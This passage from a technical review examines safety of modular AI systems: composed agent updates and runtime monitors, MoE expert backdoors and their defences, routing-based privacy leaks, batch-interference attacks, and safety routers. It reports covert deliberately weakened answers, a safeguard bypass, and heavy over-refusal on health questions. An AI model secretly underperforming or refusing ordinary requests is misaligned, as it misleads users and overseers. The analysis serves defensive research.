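The 18 failures with three updates are the most important result, because a developer who had tested each update alone and every pair would have approved those combinations.

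The researchers point out that these percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents fail. The AgentDojo requests were 60 variants of one task, calculating a refund, and the updates could form only ten pairs and nine triples, so the same few combinations must account for many of the failures. In Agent Security Bench, the researchers deliberately gave each agent a new tool that the task did not call for and that could do something consequential.

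Checking updates one at a time was still useful. On AgentDojo, 443 of the 600 candidate pairs were ineligible because the original harness or a single update had failed a safety or usefulness check.

### A million versions

If a developer offers 20 optional modules that customers can switch on or off, there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible versions. At ten minutes per test, one machine would need about 20 years to test them all. Testing only the individual modules, pairs and triples would take 1,350 runs, or a little over nine days, but could miss a failure that occurs only when four modules are on together.

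Software testers reduce the work by covering many pairs at once. For 20 modules, eight well-chosen versions of the system are enough to include every on-off setting of every pair. But each version also has the other modules on or off, and one of those settings may hide a failure. For example, a safety module could make a dangerous pair look harmless until a customer removes the safety module.

Public collections are far larger. Ding considers a repository of 10,000 adapters, which has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples, so its operators can't test them all before release. Agent harnesses pose a further problem because they keep changing. If memory, instructions and tools each have 100 possible states, one new tool creates 10,200 new combinations with the other two components.

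Zhang and colleagues propose checking combinations when an agent uses them. Their monitor keeps a list of known and suspected interactions. When all the components in a listed interaction become active, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect. With two updates, this reduced the number of failures from 43 to 3, while checking 20 to 34% of the agents' actions. Retesting the whole harness after each update left 12 failures, because a test can't reveal an interaction that it never activates.

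The monitor checked actions against the same criteria that the benchmarks used to define a violation. It would often lack this advantage in practice, because an operator may not know in advance what a violation looks like. A similar monitor for modules inside a network would also need a list of suspected interactions, which would be hard to write when nobody knows which internal changes produce a harmful answer.

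### How engineers combine checked parts

Engineers have a good reply to the claim that safety can't be built up from parts. They specify what each part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. For a program module $M$, a common notation is

$$\{P\}\; M\; \{Q\}$$

which means that if condition $P$ holds when $M$ starts, $M$ will not crash, and $Q$ will hold if it finishes. Two modules can be joined when each one's guarantees satisfy the other's assumptions.

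Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation*, applied this approach to a program with one module in C and another in a small language modelled on Rust. The C module stores data in an array with ten places. To find the right place, it calls a function in the other module that divides a key by a given number and returns the remainder. The function assumes that the number is not zero and guarantees that the remainder is smaller than the number. The C module supplies the number 10, so the assumption holds and the remainder is between 0 and 9. The C module therefore never reads outside its array.

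Although the two modules call each other, the researchers verified them separately, and a computer checked the proof that the linked program is safe. This is consistent with Spera's theorem, because the agents in the theorem have only been shown not to reach the forbidden result alone. That doesn't limit what they pass to each other. A stronger guarantee would prevent the leak. If the agent that reads patients' records never passes them to an agent that can send messages outside the hospital, the two can work together safely.

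In this program, however, safety means the absence of specific errors, such as division by zero or invalid memory access. These errors have exact definitions, and the proof covers every possible input. Helpfulness to a criminal has no exact definition, and a test of a language model covers only the requests someone thought to include.

### What a neural module could promise

The most basic assumption in adding a module is that it was made for the model it will join. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes a check that admits an adapter only if its stated base model exactly matches the one in use. Among four adapters for one Mistral model, the check found two made for earlier versions. It also rejects adapters whose weights have hardly changed from the base, which suggests a defective file. Such checks take little compute and catch real mistakes, but an adapter can pass them and still make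 the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Another option is to inspect the direction of the weight changes. Ma and colleagues compared a base model with a copy from which someone had removed refusals, and used the difference to identify a "safety subspace" $\mathcal{S}$, a small set of directions linked to refusing. They then measured how much of a new task vector lies in it:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert P_{\mathcal{S}}\,\tau \rVert^2}{\lVert \tau \rVert^2}$$

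where $P_{\mathcal{S}}\,\tau$ is the part of $\tau$ inside the subspace. Mathematics and code skills had an overlap of about 0.001, compared with 0.99 for a model whose refusals had been removed in the same way as the copy's. But a model that had lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning also had an overlap of only 0.001, and merging it into Qwen raised harmful responses from 20% to 47%. A low overlap therefore can't serve as a guarantee.

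A more promising rule is that a module should do almost nothing outside its own subject. *Palette* (2026) applies this rule to adapters that relax refusals in particular domains for users with permission to work there. Training pushes each adapter to leave the model's internal vectors unchanged on other domains, so the adapters can be added together without training a separate one for every combination of domains. The rule's assumption is that a request falls outside the module's domain, and its guarantee is that the module then leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

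Small deviations can still accumulate. Suppose each of 20 adapters changes a layer's output by at most 1% outside its domain. On a request that concerns only one of them, the other 19 could change the output by up to 19% if their effects all pointed the same way. The rule also doesn't cover requests that fall in two domains at once, such as a question about both virology and laboratory software. Both adapters are supposed to act on such requests, which is where a joint failure could occur. Training enforces the rule only on examples, so adapters tend to follow it but are not proven to stay within the limit.

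The frozen anchor expert in FlexOlmo and BAR is an informal interface. It helps make separately trained experts useful together but doesn't limit what they do in combination. GRAM's modules also combined well, in tests that measured only loss and not whether the model behaved safely.

### Testing only the versions in use

A company that offers only four versions of a model doesn't have to test a million. It can test each of the four as a complete model instead of inferring the safety of the whole from its parts. This is probably the best available approach for a hosted service with a few fixed versions. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends combining standard safety tests of merged models with deliberate attempts to break them, and checking whether safety changes with capability.

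Like tests of any other language model, tests of complete versions can miss attacks and requests that nobody tried, including those that activate a rare combination of modules. They also have to be repeated after changes. If 16 versions share a coding module, replacing it means retesting all 16, which reduces the saving from training that module separately.

The approach doesn't work when users choose the combination. Someone who downloads a base model and five adapters from different developers may have a combination that nobody has run before. The developers can test their own adapters, and perhaps the most popular combinations, but only the person who assembles the model knows which combination needs testing.

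## What must users and contributors of shared parts trust?

Someone who builds a model from other people's parts can test it, but a test reveals little about parts it doesn't activate. Since 2025, researchers have shown that a contributed expert can carry hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. The best defences they have measured either need a trusted copy of the model or make the model noticeably worse. Contributors have to trust the host not to misuse their weights or expose their data. Users have to trust the operator to guard the model's routing records as carefully as the text itself, and to prevent other people's requests from changing the answers they get.

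### Why a rarely used expert is hard to vet

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only on inputs someone chose in advance. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor in any model because they are unlikely to include those inputs. Every test of a dense model at least uses all the weights, but an MoE model runs an expert only when the router selects it. If the router selects an expert for one token in 100,000, a test of 100,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of never running that expert.

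A host can close that gap by making every expert run. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) describes a way to add private experts to a frozen public model. Every new expert must receive tokens and usable gradients during training, and the developers compare fingerprints of the public model from before and after to confirm that it hasn't changed. These checks catch dead experts and accidental changes, but they can't show what an expert will do on untested inputs.

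*BadMoE* (2025) tested that limitation by altering two experts in each of three MoE models and forcing those experts to run on 200 ordinary inputs. The hidden behaviour never appeared, because it depended on the input as well as the expert. A host should still run every expert, but a clean result is only weak evidence that there is no hidden behaviour.

Forced routing is more informative about accidental weaknesses. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) sends tokens to experts the router would not have selected and measures how much the loss rises. A training method designed for such cases reduced the rise by 4.3%.

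### Defences against a bad expert

*BadMoE* also tested several ways to remove the hidden behaviour. Without any defence, the behaviour appeared on at least 98% of the inputs designed to trigger it.

| Defence | How often the behaviour remained | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the altered experts from a trusted copy | 0% in all three models | The host needs the copy and has to know which experts to restore |
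| Delete rarely used experts | 0% in Mixtral and OLMoE | OLMoE's score for summaries fell from 31.6 to 5.9 |
| Send tokens away from rarely used experts | 18% in Mixtral, 0.5% in OLMoE | OLMoE's summary score fell to 22.1, and Mixtral's accuracy in classifying products fell from 75% to 56% |
| Fine-tune on 4,000 clean examples | 92.5% in Mixtral | Little benefit |

Deleting rarely used experts does a lot of damage because many of them are necessary. Rerouting does less damage, and it worked better in OLMoE, where it blocked eight of 64 experts per layer, than in Mixtral, where it blocked two of eight.

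Restoring an expert from a trusted copy works when someone has tampered with an existing model. A newly contributed expert has no earlier trusted version, so the host would leave it out instead. FlexOlmo's basic design makes this easy, but in BAR the host would also have to recompute the shared layers. Modularity therefore helps a host respond to a suspect expert more than it helps the host find one.

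*BadMoE* compared a suspect Mixtral model with a trusted one to find altered experts. The best signal was the size of the experts' outputs, which flagged 55% of the test inputs in the altered model and 1% in an honestly fine-tuned one. Changes in routing were no better than chance. The comparison also identified which two experts had changed, but honest fine-tuning changes weights by about as much, so the host would know which experts to inspect but not whether the change was malicious.

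Hosts could also limit how much any one expert contributes. A cap on the routing weight alone is not enough, because an expert with a weight of 0.2 and an output of length 50 contributes as much as one with a weight of 0.5 and an output of length 20. The limit has to apply to the product. For a maximum contribution $c$, the layer would use

$$g_i\,E_i(x) \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert}\right)$$

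Nobody seems to have published measurements of how well such a cap works against hidden behaviour. A low cap would also restrict harmless specialists, and a small change in one layer can still make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

Retraining the router, which is optional in FlexOlmo and required in BAR, also appears to be untested as a defence. The host would retrain on ordinary text, which probably doesn't contain the inputs that trigger an attack. The poor result of clean fine-tuning is another reason for caution.

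### Inspecting weights and watching answers

Some detectors examine the weights without running the model. This suits public collections of adapters, where the host may have thousands of files to screen without knowing what to look for. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) screens adapters using statistics computed from their matrices. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a score that flagged every planted behaviour in its test models. However, two harmless models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate also exceeded the threshold, by 5 and 6%. Independent contributors will use many different training settings, so such false alarms could be common. The paper recommends a normalised version of its score to reduce them.

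A detector can also fail completely on a new kind of backdoor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one detector, PEFTGuard, caught none of the backdoored adapters made with one newer method.

Another approach is to monitor the model while it answers. Many operators speed up a large model with a small draft model, which proposes the next few tokens for the large one to accept or reject. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats a sudden drop in agreement between the two as a warning. In tests on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this method separated normal from suspect requests with scores of 0.929 to 0.974, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tested model was dense, and the method requires a clean draft model. Agreement with a general draft model might also drop whenever a harmless expert handles its specialty, so the results may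 not carry over to contributed experts.

### What a signature guarantees

Provenance records show where a part came from. A contributor can sign a file cryptographically, and the host can then confirm that nobody has changed it since. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a common standard, OpenSSF Model Signing, which NVIDIA uses for every model it publishes in its catalogue. But operators often compress a model before running it, and the original signature does not cover the compressed version.

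Signing only the weights also leaves out the templates and settings that shape a model's input. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that this gap matters in practice, and that signing the whole package and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack it studied. It also reports that public model collections rarely do this.

If experts run on different people's computers, the host also has to trust the results those computers send back. In *When MoE Meets Blockchain*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a shared ledger to verify and record the experts' outputs, and found that their system was more robust to altered data than an ordinary distributed MoE. Such a ledger can show that a machine ran the agreed expert correctly, but neither a ledger nor a signature can show that the expert was safe to begin with. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*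 (2026) makes the same distinction for software records generally, since they establish a file's origin and integrity but not the safety of the system that uses it.

### What contributors risk

A contributor who shares weights instead of documents still reveals a little of the text, as Shi and colleagues found when they tried to extract it from FlexOlmo. Routing can also reveal whether a particular document was in the training data. For a hospital, confirming that one patient's record was there could itself breach that patient's privacy.

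Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, fine-tuned three small MoE models on three kinds of text and tested how well an outsider could recognise the training examples. The outsider could see the model's output probabilities and its average use of each expert (the routing data), and had the public base model and similar text for comparison. The detection threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of texts that were not training examples. For OLMoE trained on scientific papers, the outsider could identify 86.9% of the training examples from output probabilities alone and 95.3% with the routing data added. Across all nine combinations of model and text, the routing data added 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points.

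Most of this leak would remain if the host hid the routing, so hosts should worry first about exposing output probabilities. Freezing the router didn't help, because fine-tuning still changed the token vectors that reached it. Adding noise to the routing data reduced the extra leak, but only by making the data less accurate for everyone, including engineers who need it to monitor the system.

*Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that patterns of expert use are lasting fingerprints of the fine-tuning data. It warns that spreading experts across several organisations' machines exposes the routing in more places. If a host publishes the complete weights, as Ai2 did with most of FlexOlmo's experts, anyone can run the model and record its routing.

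Contributors must also trust the host not to reuse or alter their expert without permission. Comparing weights may not settle a dispute, because someone can reorder an expert's neurons without changing what it computes. *RouteMark* (2025) proposes routing-based fingerprints that could help a contributor show that someone has reused, replaced or modified an expert. The contributor would need access to the suspect model's routing to check the fingerprint, and the model's operator has good reason to keep that routing private.

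### When strangers' requests share a batch

Operators process many people's requests together because it uses the hardware more efficiently. One person's request can affect another's if each expert can take only a fixed number of tokens per batch, a limit that developers first adopted for training. Suppose an expert has room for 40 tokens, and earlier requests in the batch fill 39 of those places. If a later request has three tokens for that expert, two of them skip it. If the earlier requests had filled only 30 places, the expert would have processed all three. The later user could therefore get a different answer from the same model for the same text, depending on what other people sent.

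Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that someone could exploit this in principle. They added a capacity limit to Mixtral 8x7B, which normally has none, and ran the prompt "1+1=" in a batch with seven other short prompts. By controlling those seven, they changed the model's most likely answer from 2 to 1. The correct answer had a probability of only 25.9% to begin with.

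The effect depended on several conditions. The limit on tokens per expert had to be tight, and the experiment failed once each expert could take half of the batch's tokens. The software had to fill each expert's places in batch order, with the target prompt near the end. The attacker's prompts had to share a batch with the target, and the attacker needed to see the output probabilities. Putting requests in random order stopped this attack, though Hayes and colleagues don't consider that a guarantee. They describe the work as a toy demonstration and were unsure whether it posed a practical risk.

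Routing without a limit, which many recent models use, removes this kind of dependence because the router scores each token separately and no token loses its place to another. However, a router that drops no tokens can still be unsafe. Under expert-choice routing, each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens in the batch, so tokens still compete. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 study that recovered another user's prompt from such a system.

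Requests can also delay one another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger the Straggler*, point out that developers balance the load during training but operators usually don't enforce this afterwards. If a batch relies heavily on one chip, every request in it therefore slows down. Access rules need checking in shared batches too. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* includes batches with mixed permissions in its tests, and uses trusted account data, not the prompt text, to determine who can use the private experts.

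### How much routing reveals about a user's text

A list of the experts a model selected for a text can reveal nearly as much as the text itself. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a network to reconstruct text from the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected. On passages of 32 tokens, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler network that processed each token's experts separately recovered 63.1%.

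A calculation shows why this is possible. Each layer selects four of 32 experts, so there are 35,960 possible sets, or about 15.1 bits of information. The model has 24 layers, which gives an upper limit of

$$24 \times \log_2 \binom{32}{4} \approx 363 \text{ bits per token.}$$

Some sets are much more common than others, which lowers the limit to 206 bits, and overlap between layers lowers it further. But picking one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only about 17.6 bits.

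The attacker in this test had the expert selections from all 24 layers and could learn from 100 million tokens of text matched with routing data. Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure reconstruction from fewer layers or across different model families, and long texts may be harder to reconstruct. As a simple precaution, operators can store and share routing logs under the same rules as users' text. Someone without the logs might still infer the routing indirectly, from measurements of the hardware. *MoEcho* (2025) studied such measurements and found that expert use differed between sets of prompts about different illnesses.

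### Why the same safety test can give different results

Even without a capacity limit, the batch can affect an answer through the same kind of rounding differences that complicate reinforcement learning. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains a 2025 finding by Thinking Machines Lab that the order in which software adds numbers depends on the batch size. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a different order can change which one the model writes, and everything after it. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), earlier researchers saw accuracy on the same tests vary by double-digit percentages between runs, even when the model always chose the most likely token.

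In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) measured how often batching changes refusals. In three small models, automated scoring suggested that 0.51% of safety results changed with the batch. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed answers and judged 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. In a larger set of 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from 0 to 2.39%, and changes from answering to refusing outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81.

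At a rate of 0.16%, batching would change an average of fewer than one result in a test of 400 harmful requests, so it can't explain large differences between safety studies. Over a million such requests, it could change 1,600 results. The models Kadadekar lists are small and dense. MoE models' results might change more often, since rounding can also alter their routing, but this doesn't seem to have been measured for refusals.

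Software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size can prevent these changes. When Kadadekar repeated 55 cases that had seemed sensitive to batching, 22 changed with the standard software and none with the fixed-order version. However, fixing the order can slow a system down substantially. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% in tokens processed per second, and notes that existing fixes don't cover systems that split experts between ordinary processors and graphics chips. *BlockLock* (2026) reduces the slowdown by keeping the batch size fixed and protecting only the requests that need a reproducible answer.

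An auditor could use such a mode to let others repeat a safety test exactly, but most users would still get the faster, less predictable version. Kadadekar therefore recommends testing refusals with the batch settings and software that the service uses. Batch size can also affect hidden behaviour. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Capacity Overflow* that image models with capacity limits can pass small-batch audits and still misbehave at the batch sizes used in deployment.

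## What changes when a router chooses between whole models?

Some AI services use a router to send each request to one of several complete models. This can save money and keep risky requests away from a model that would handle them badly. But the router's choice then determines which safeguards apply, and tests of the individual models don't reveal routing mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run such systems and changed them often, so test results can go out of date within weeks.

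### The threshold rule

A router between whole models usually makes one choice per message, not one per token. *RouteLLM* (2024) describes the basic design for two models, a strong and expensive one such as GPT-4 and a weaker, cheaper one such as Mixtral 8x7B. A small predictor estimates $p(q)$, the probability that the strong model would answer request $q$ better. The router uses the strong model if

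$$p(q) > \alpha$$

and the weak one otherwise. Raising the threshold $\alpha$ sends more requests to the cheap model.

Prices can help to set the threshold. Suppose a good answer is worth $v$, the models cost $c_s$ and $c_w$ per request, and their predicted chances of answering well are $a_s$ and $a_w$. The strong model is worth its extra cost when

$$a_s(q) - a_w(q) > \frac{c_s - c_w}{v}$$

In an invented example, the strong model costs 10 cents per request, the weak one costs 1 cent, and a good answer is worth 30 cents. The strong model is worth the extra 9 cents only if it raises the probability of a good answer by more than the threshold of 9/30 = 0.30. Of 1,000 requests, 700 are easy, and both models answer 95% of them well. On the 300 hard requests, the strong model succeeds 90% of the time and the weak one 50%. The strong model's advantage is 0 on easy requests and 0.40 on hard ones,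 so only the hard ones should go to it.

| Policy | Cost | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model only | $10.00 | 815 |
| Strong model only | $100.00 | 935 |
| Perfect router | $37.00 | 935 |
| Router that misjudges 10% of easy and 20% of hard requests | $37.90 | 911 |

The imperfect router loses 24 good answers but costs only 90 cents more than the perfect one, so a company that watched only its spending would hardly notice the errors.

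According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), RouteLLM's routers also worked with new pairs of models, but less well when the two new models differed in quality on different requests than the old pair did. Replacing either model can therefore make a router's predictions less accurate, even if the router itself hasn't changed.

For safety, the score is the probability $p$ that a request is dangerous. If missing a dangerous request is $m$ times as bad as switching a harmless one, the router should switch when $p \times m > 1 - p$, or $p > 1/(1 + m)$. With $m = 999$, it should switch when $p$ exceeds 0.1%. A cautious safety router will therefore switch many harmless requests even if its estimates are accurate.

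### OpenAI's routers

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests, such as to think hard. Once a user reaches a usage limit, a smaller version of each model takes over. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals that include when users switch models, which answers they prefer and measured correctness, but none of these three directly measures safety.

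After the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that users missed their old models, developers complained of worse performance, and many people blamed the router. OpenAI later reduced the router's role. In December 2025, it stopped switching Free and Go users to reasoning models automatically, according to release notes quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The news site The Decoder reported that by March 2026 automatic switching had become an option in a settings menu. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from later that year, still called the product "a single auto-switching system". Anyone testing ChatGPT in this period would have had to record the date, subscription plan and settings to know what they had tested.

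OpenAI also began to use routing for safety. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that some sensitive conversations would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. The announcement, quoted by the blogger Reece (2025), gave the example of a user showing signs of acute distress.

Later that month, some users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models during their conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed a test of "a new safety routing system" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The system could send a message on a sensitive or emotional topic to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. Each switch applied to only one message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

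Part of the complaint was that "sensitive and emotional topics" covers much more than acute distress. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (lex-au, 2025) objected to this difference and to the lack of notice. It is based on one user's conversation, so it shows why people were annoyed but not how often the router switched without good reason.

OpenAI improved its default model at about the same time. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3 update that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. This makes the router's misses less harmful, because a person it fails to redirect still gets a more suitable answer.

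### Anthropic's fallback

OpenAI's safety router sends people to a model that should handle a delicate conversation better, while Anthropic's Fable models use routing to send risky requests to a less capable model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards so that anyone can use it. Classifiers create two sets of capabilities from one set of weights, whereas GRAM would do this by removing modules.

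When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train competing models on Claude's outputs. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests they flagged, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains how switching works in Anthropic's apps. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger a switch even if the user's question is harmless. Opus then answers for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers who build on the models have to turn on fallback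 themselves, or their software receives a refusal when a request is flagged.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that one safeguard initially had Fable itself give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without notifying the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected strongly, and within two days the company announced that it would visibly route such requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

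*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's reason for hiding the safeguard. A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it to find its limits, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Despite this advantage, Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong tradeoff. A user who gets a weakened answer can't tell whether the cause is the safeguard or the difficulty of the problem. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also worried that academic researchers would be unable to benchmark the model.

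### How often the router is wrong

If dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier flags are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it flags 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. This is the best argument for sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, since the harmless ones still get an answer.

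Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block, and the company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Understanding AI found that, on the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch.

Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect independently in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*. Between June 9 and 12, they entered 500 common health questions into Fable 5, each in a new conversation. The service sent 243 (48.6%) to Opus 4.8. A safety interruption stopped Fable partway through answering another 21, which could leave a reader with part of an explanation and none of the warnings that usually follow.

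Cancer questions triggered fallback most often, at 89%. Only one of 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment triggered it, perhaps because those questions used fewer disease names. Fable answered a question about whether high blood pressure can cause blue lips, but the same question about low blood pressure went to Opus.

Anthropic's figure of under 5% covers whole sessions on every subject, so the 48.6% doesn't contradict it. The 48.6% is also not exactly an error rate, because the researchers did not have anyone separately judge whether each question was harmless. They took the first 500 of 3,173 questions in alphabetical order, not a random sample, but adjusting for the mix of questions in the full list gave almost the same result. They did not record Opus's answers, so some or all of the users' questions might still have received good ones.

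Anthropic's published figures don't include error rates either. The share of sessions with a fallback includes both correct and mistaken switches. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. The drop could be due to fewer false alarms or more missed dangers. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before, which would rule out more missed dangers, but this can't be confirmed from the number of blocked requests alone.

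### What a safety test covers

Let $d$ be the share of harmful requests that the router sends to the fallback model. If the fallback model answers a fraction $h_f$ of those, and the main model answers a fraction $h_m$ of the ones the router missed, the service answers

$$H = d\,h_f + (1 - d)\,h_m$$

of all harmful requests. Suppose the fallback model answers 2% and the main model 20%. With $d = 0.9$, the service answers 3.8%. With $d = 0.7$, it answers 7.4%, although neither model has changed.

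Testing the router separately may not be enough either. A disguised request could get past both the router and the main model, so the requests the router misses may be the ones the main model is most likely to answer. If it answers 60% of them, the service's rate at $d = 0.9$ rises to 7.8%. The evaluator therefore has to send harmful requests through the whole service, as the theorem on composed safety would suggest.

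Published tests often cover only part of a routed system. Help Net Security reports that three outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, tested the underlying model before the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Such tests are needed to judge what could happen if the classifiers fail, but they don't measure how often that happens. In Anthropic's own cyber tests of Fable 5, the classifiers prevented any progress on the tasks. But Anthropic ran Fable in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, so the results don't show how far a user could get with the fallback model's help.

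In June, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then found that Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could identify the same ones, and took this as evidence that the bypass had exposed no special capability. It also means that falling back to a weaker model withholds only what that model can't do or has learned to refuse.

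Some answers come from two models. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a classifier interrupts Fable while its answer is appearing on screen, a developer's software can have Opus continue from the unfinished text. If the software waits for the complete answer before displaying it, Opus starts over without seeing Fable's text. Separate tests of Fable and Opus would not cover an answer that one began and the other finished.

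A test of the complete service avoids these gaps, but its results apply only until the next update. Anthropic announced at least four changes to Fable's routing in the five months after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the August change.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 10–11 | Hidden limits on AI-development requests become a fallback to Opus 4.8 | Users see every switch |
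| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | Blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases, but flags more harmless coding requests |
| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier, with Opus 5 as the fallback model | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| November 9 | Release of Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The health study appeared on October 7, two months after Anthropic replaced the classifier that the study measured. If the August update reduced fallbacks on those 500 questions by the same 85%, the rate would have fallen from 48.6% to about 7%. Another advantage of the design is that Anthropic could correct an overcautious classifier in weeks without retraining Fable.

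Adiniaev and colleagues recommend that auditors report fallback rates alongside answer quality and repeat their audits when a service changes. To measure fallback rates, auditors need to know which model wrote each answer. Anthropic's service for developers includes the model's name in every response, so an auditor can count the switches automatically. In OpenAI's 2025 test, users had to ask which model had answered.
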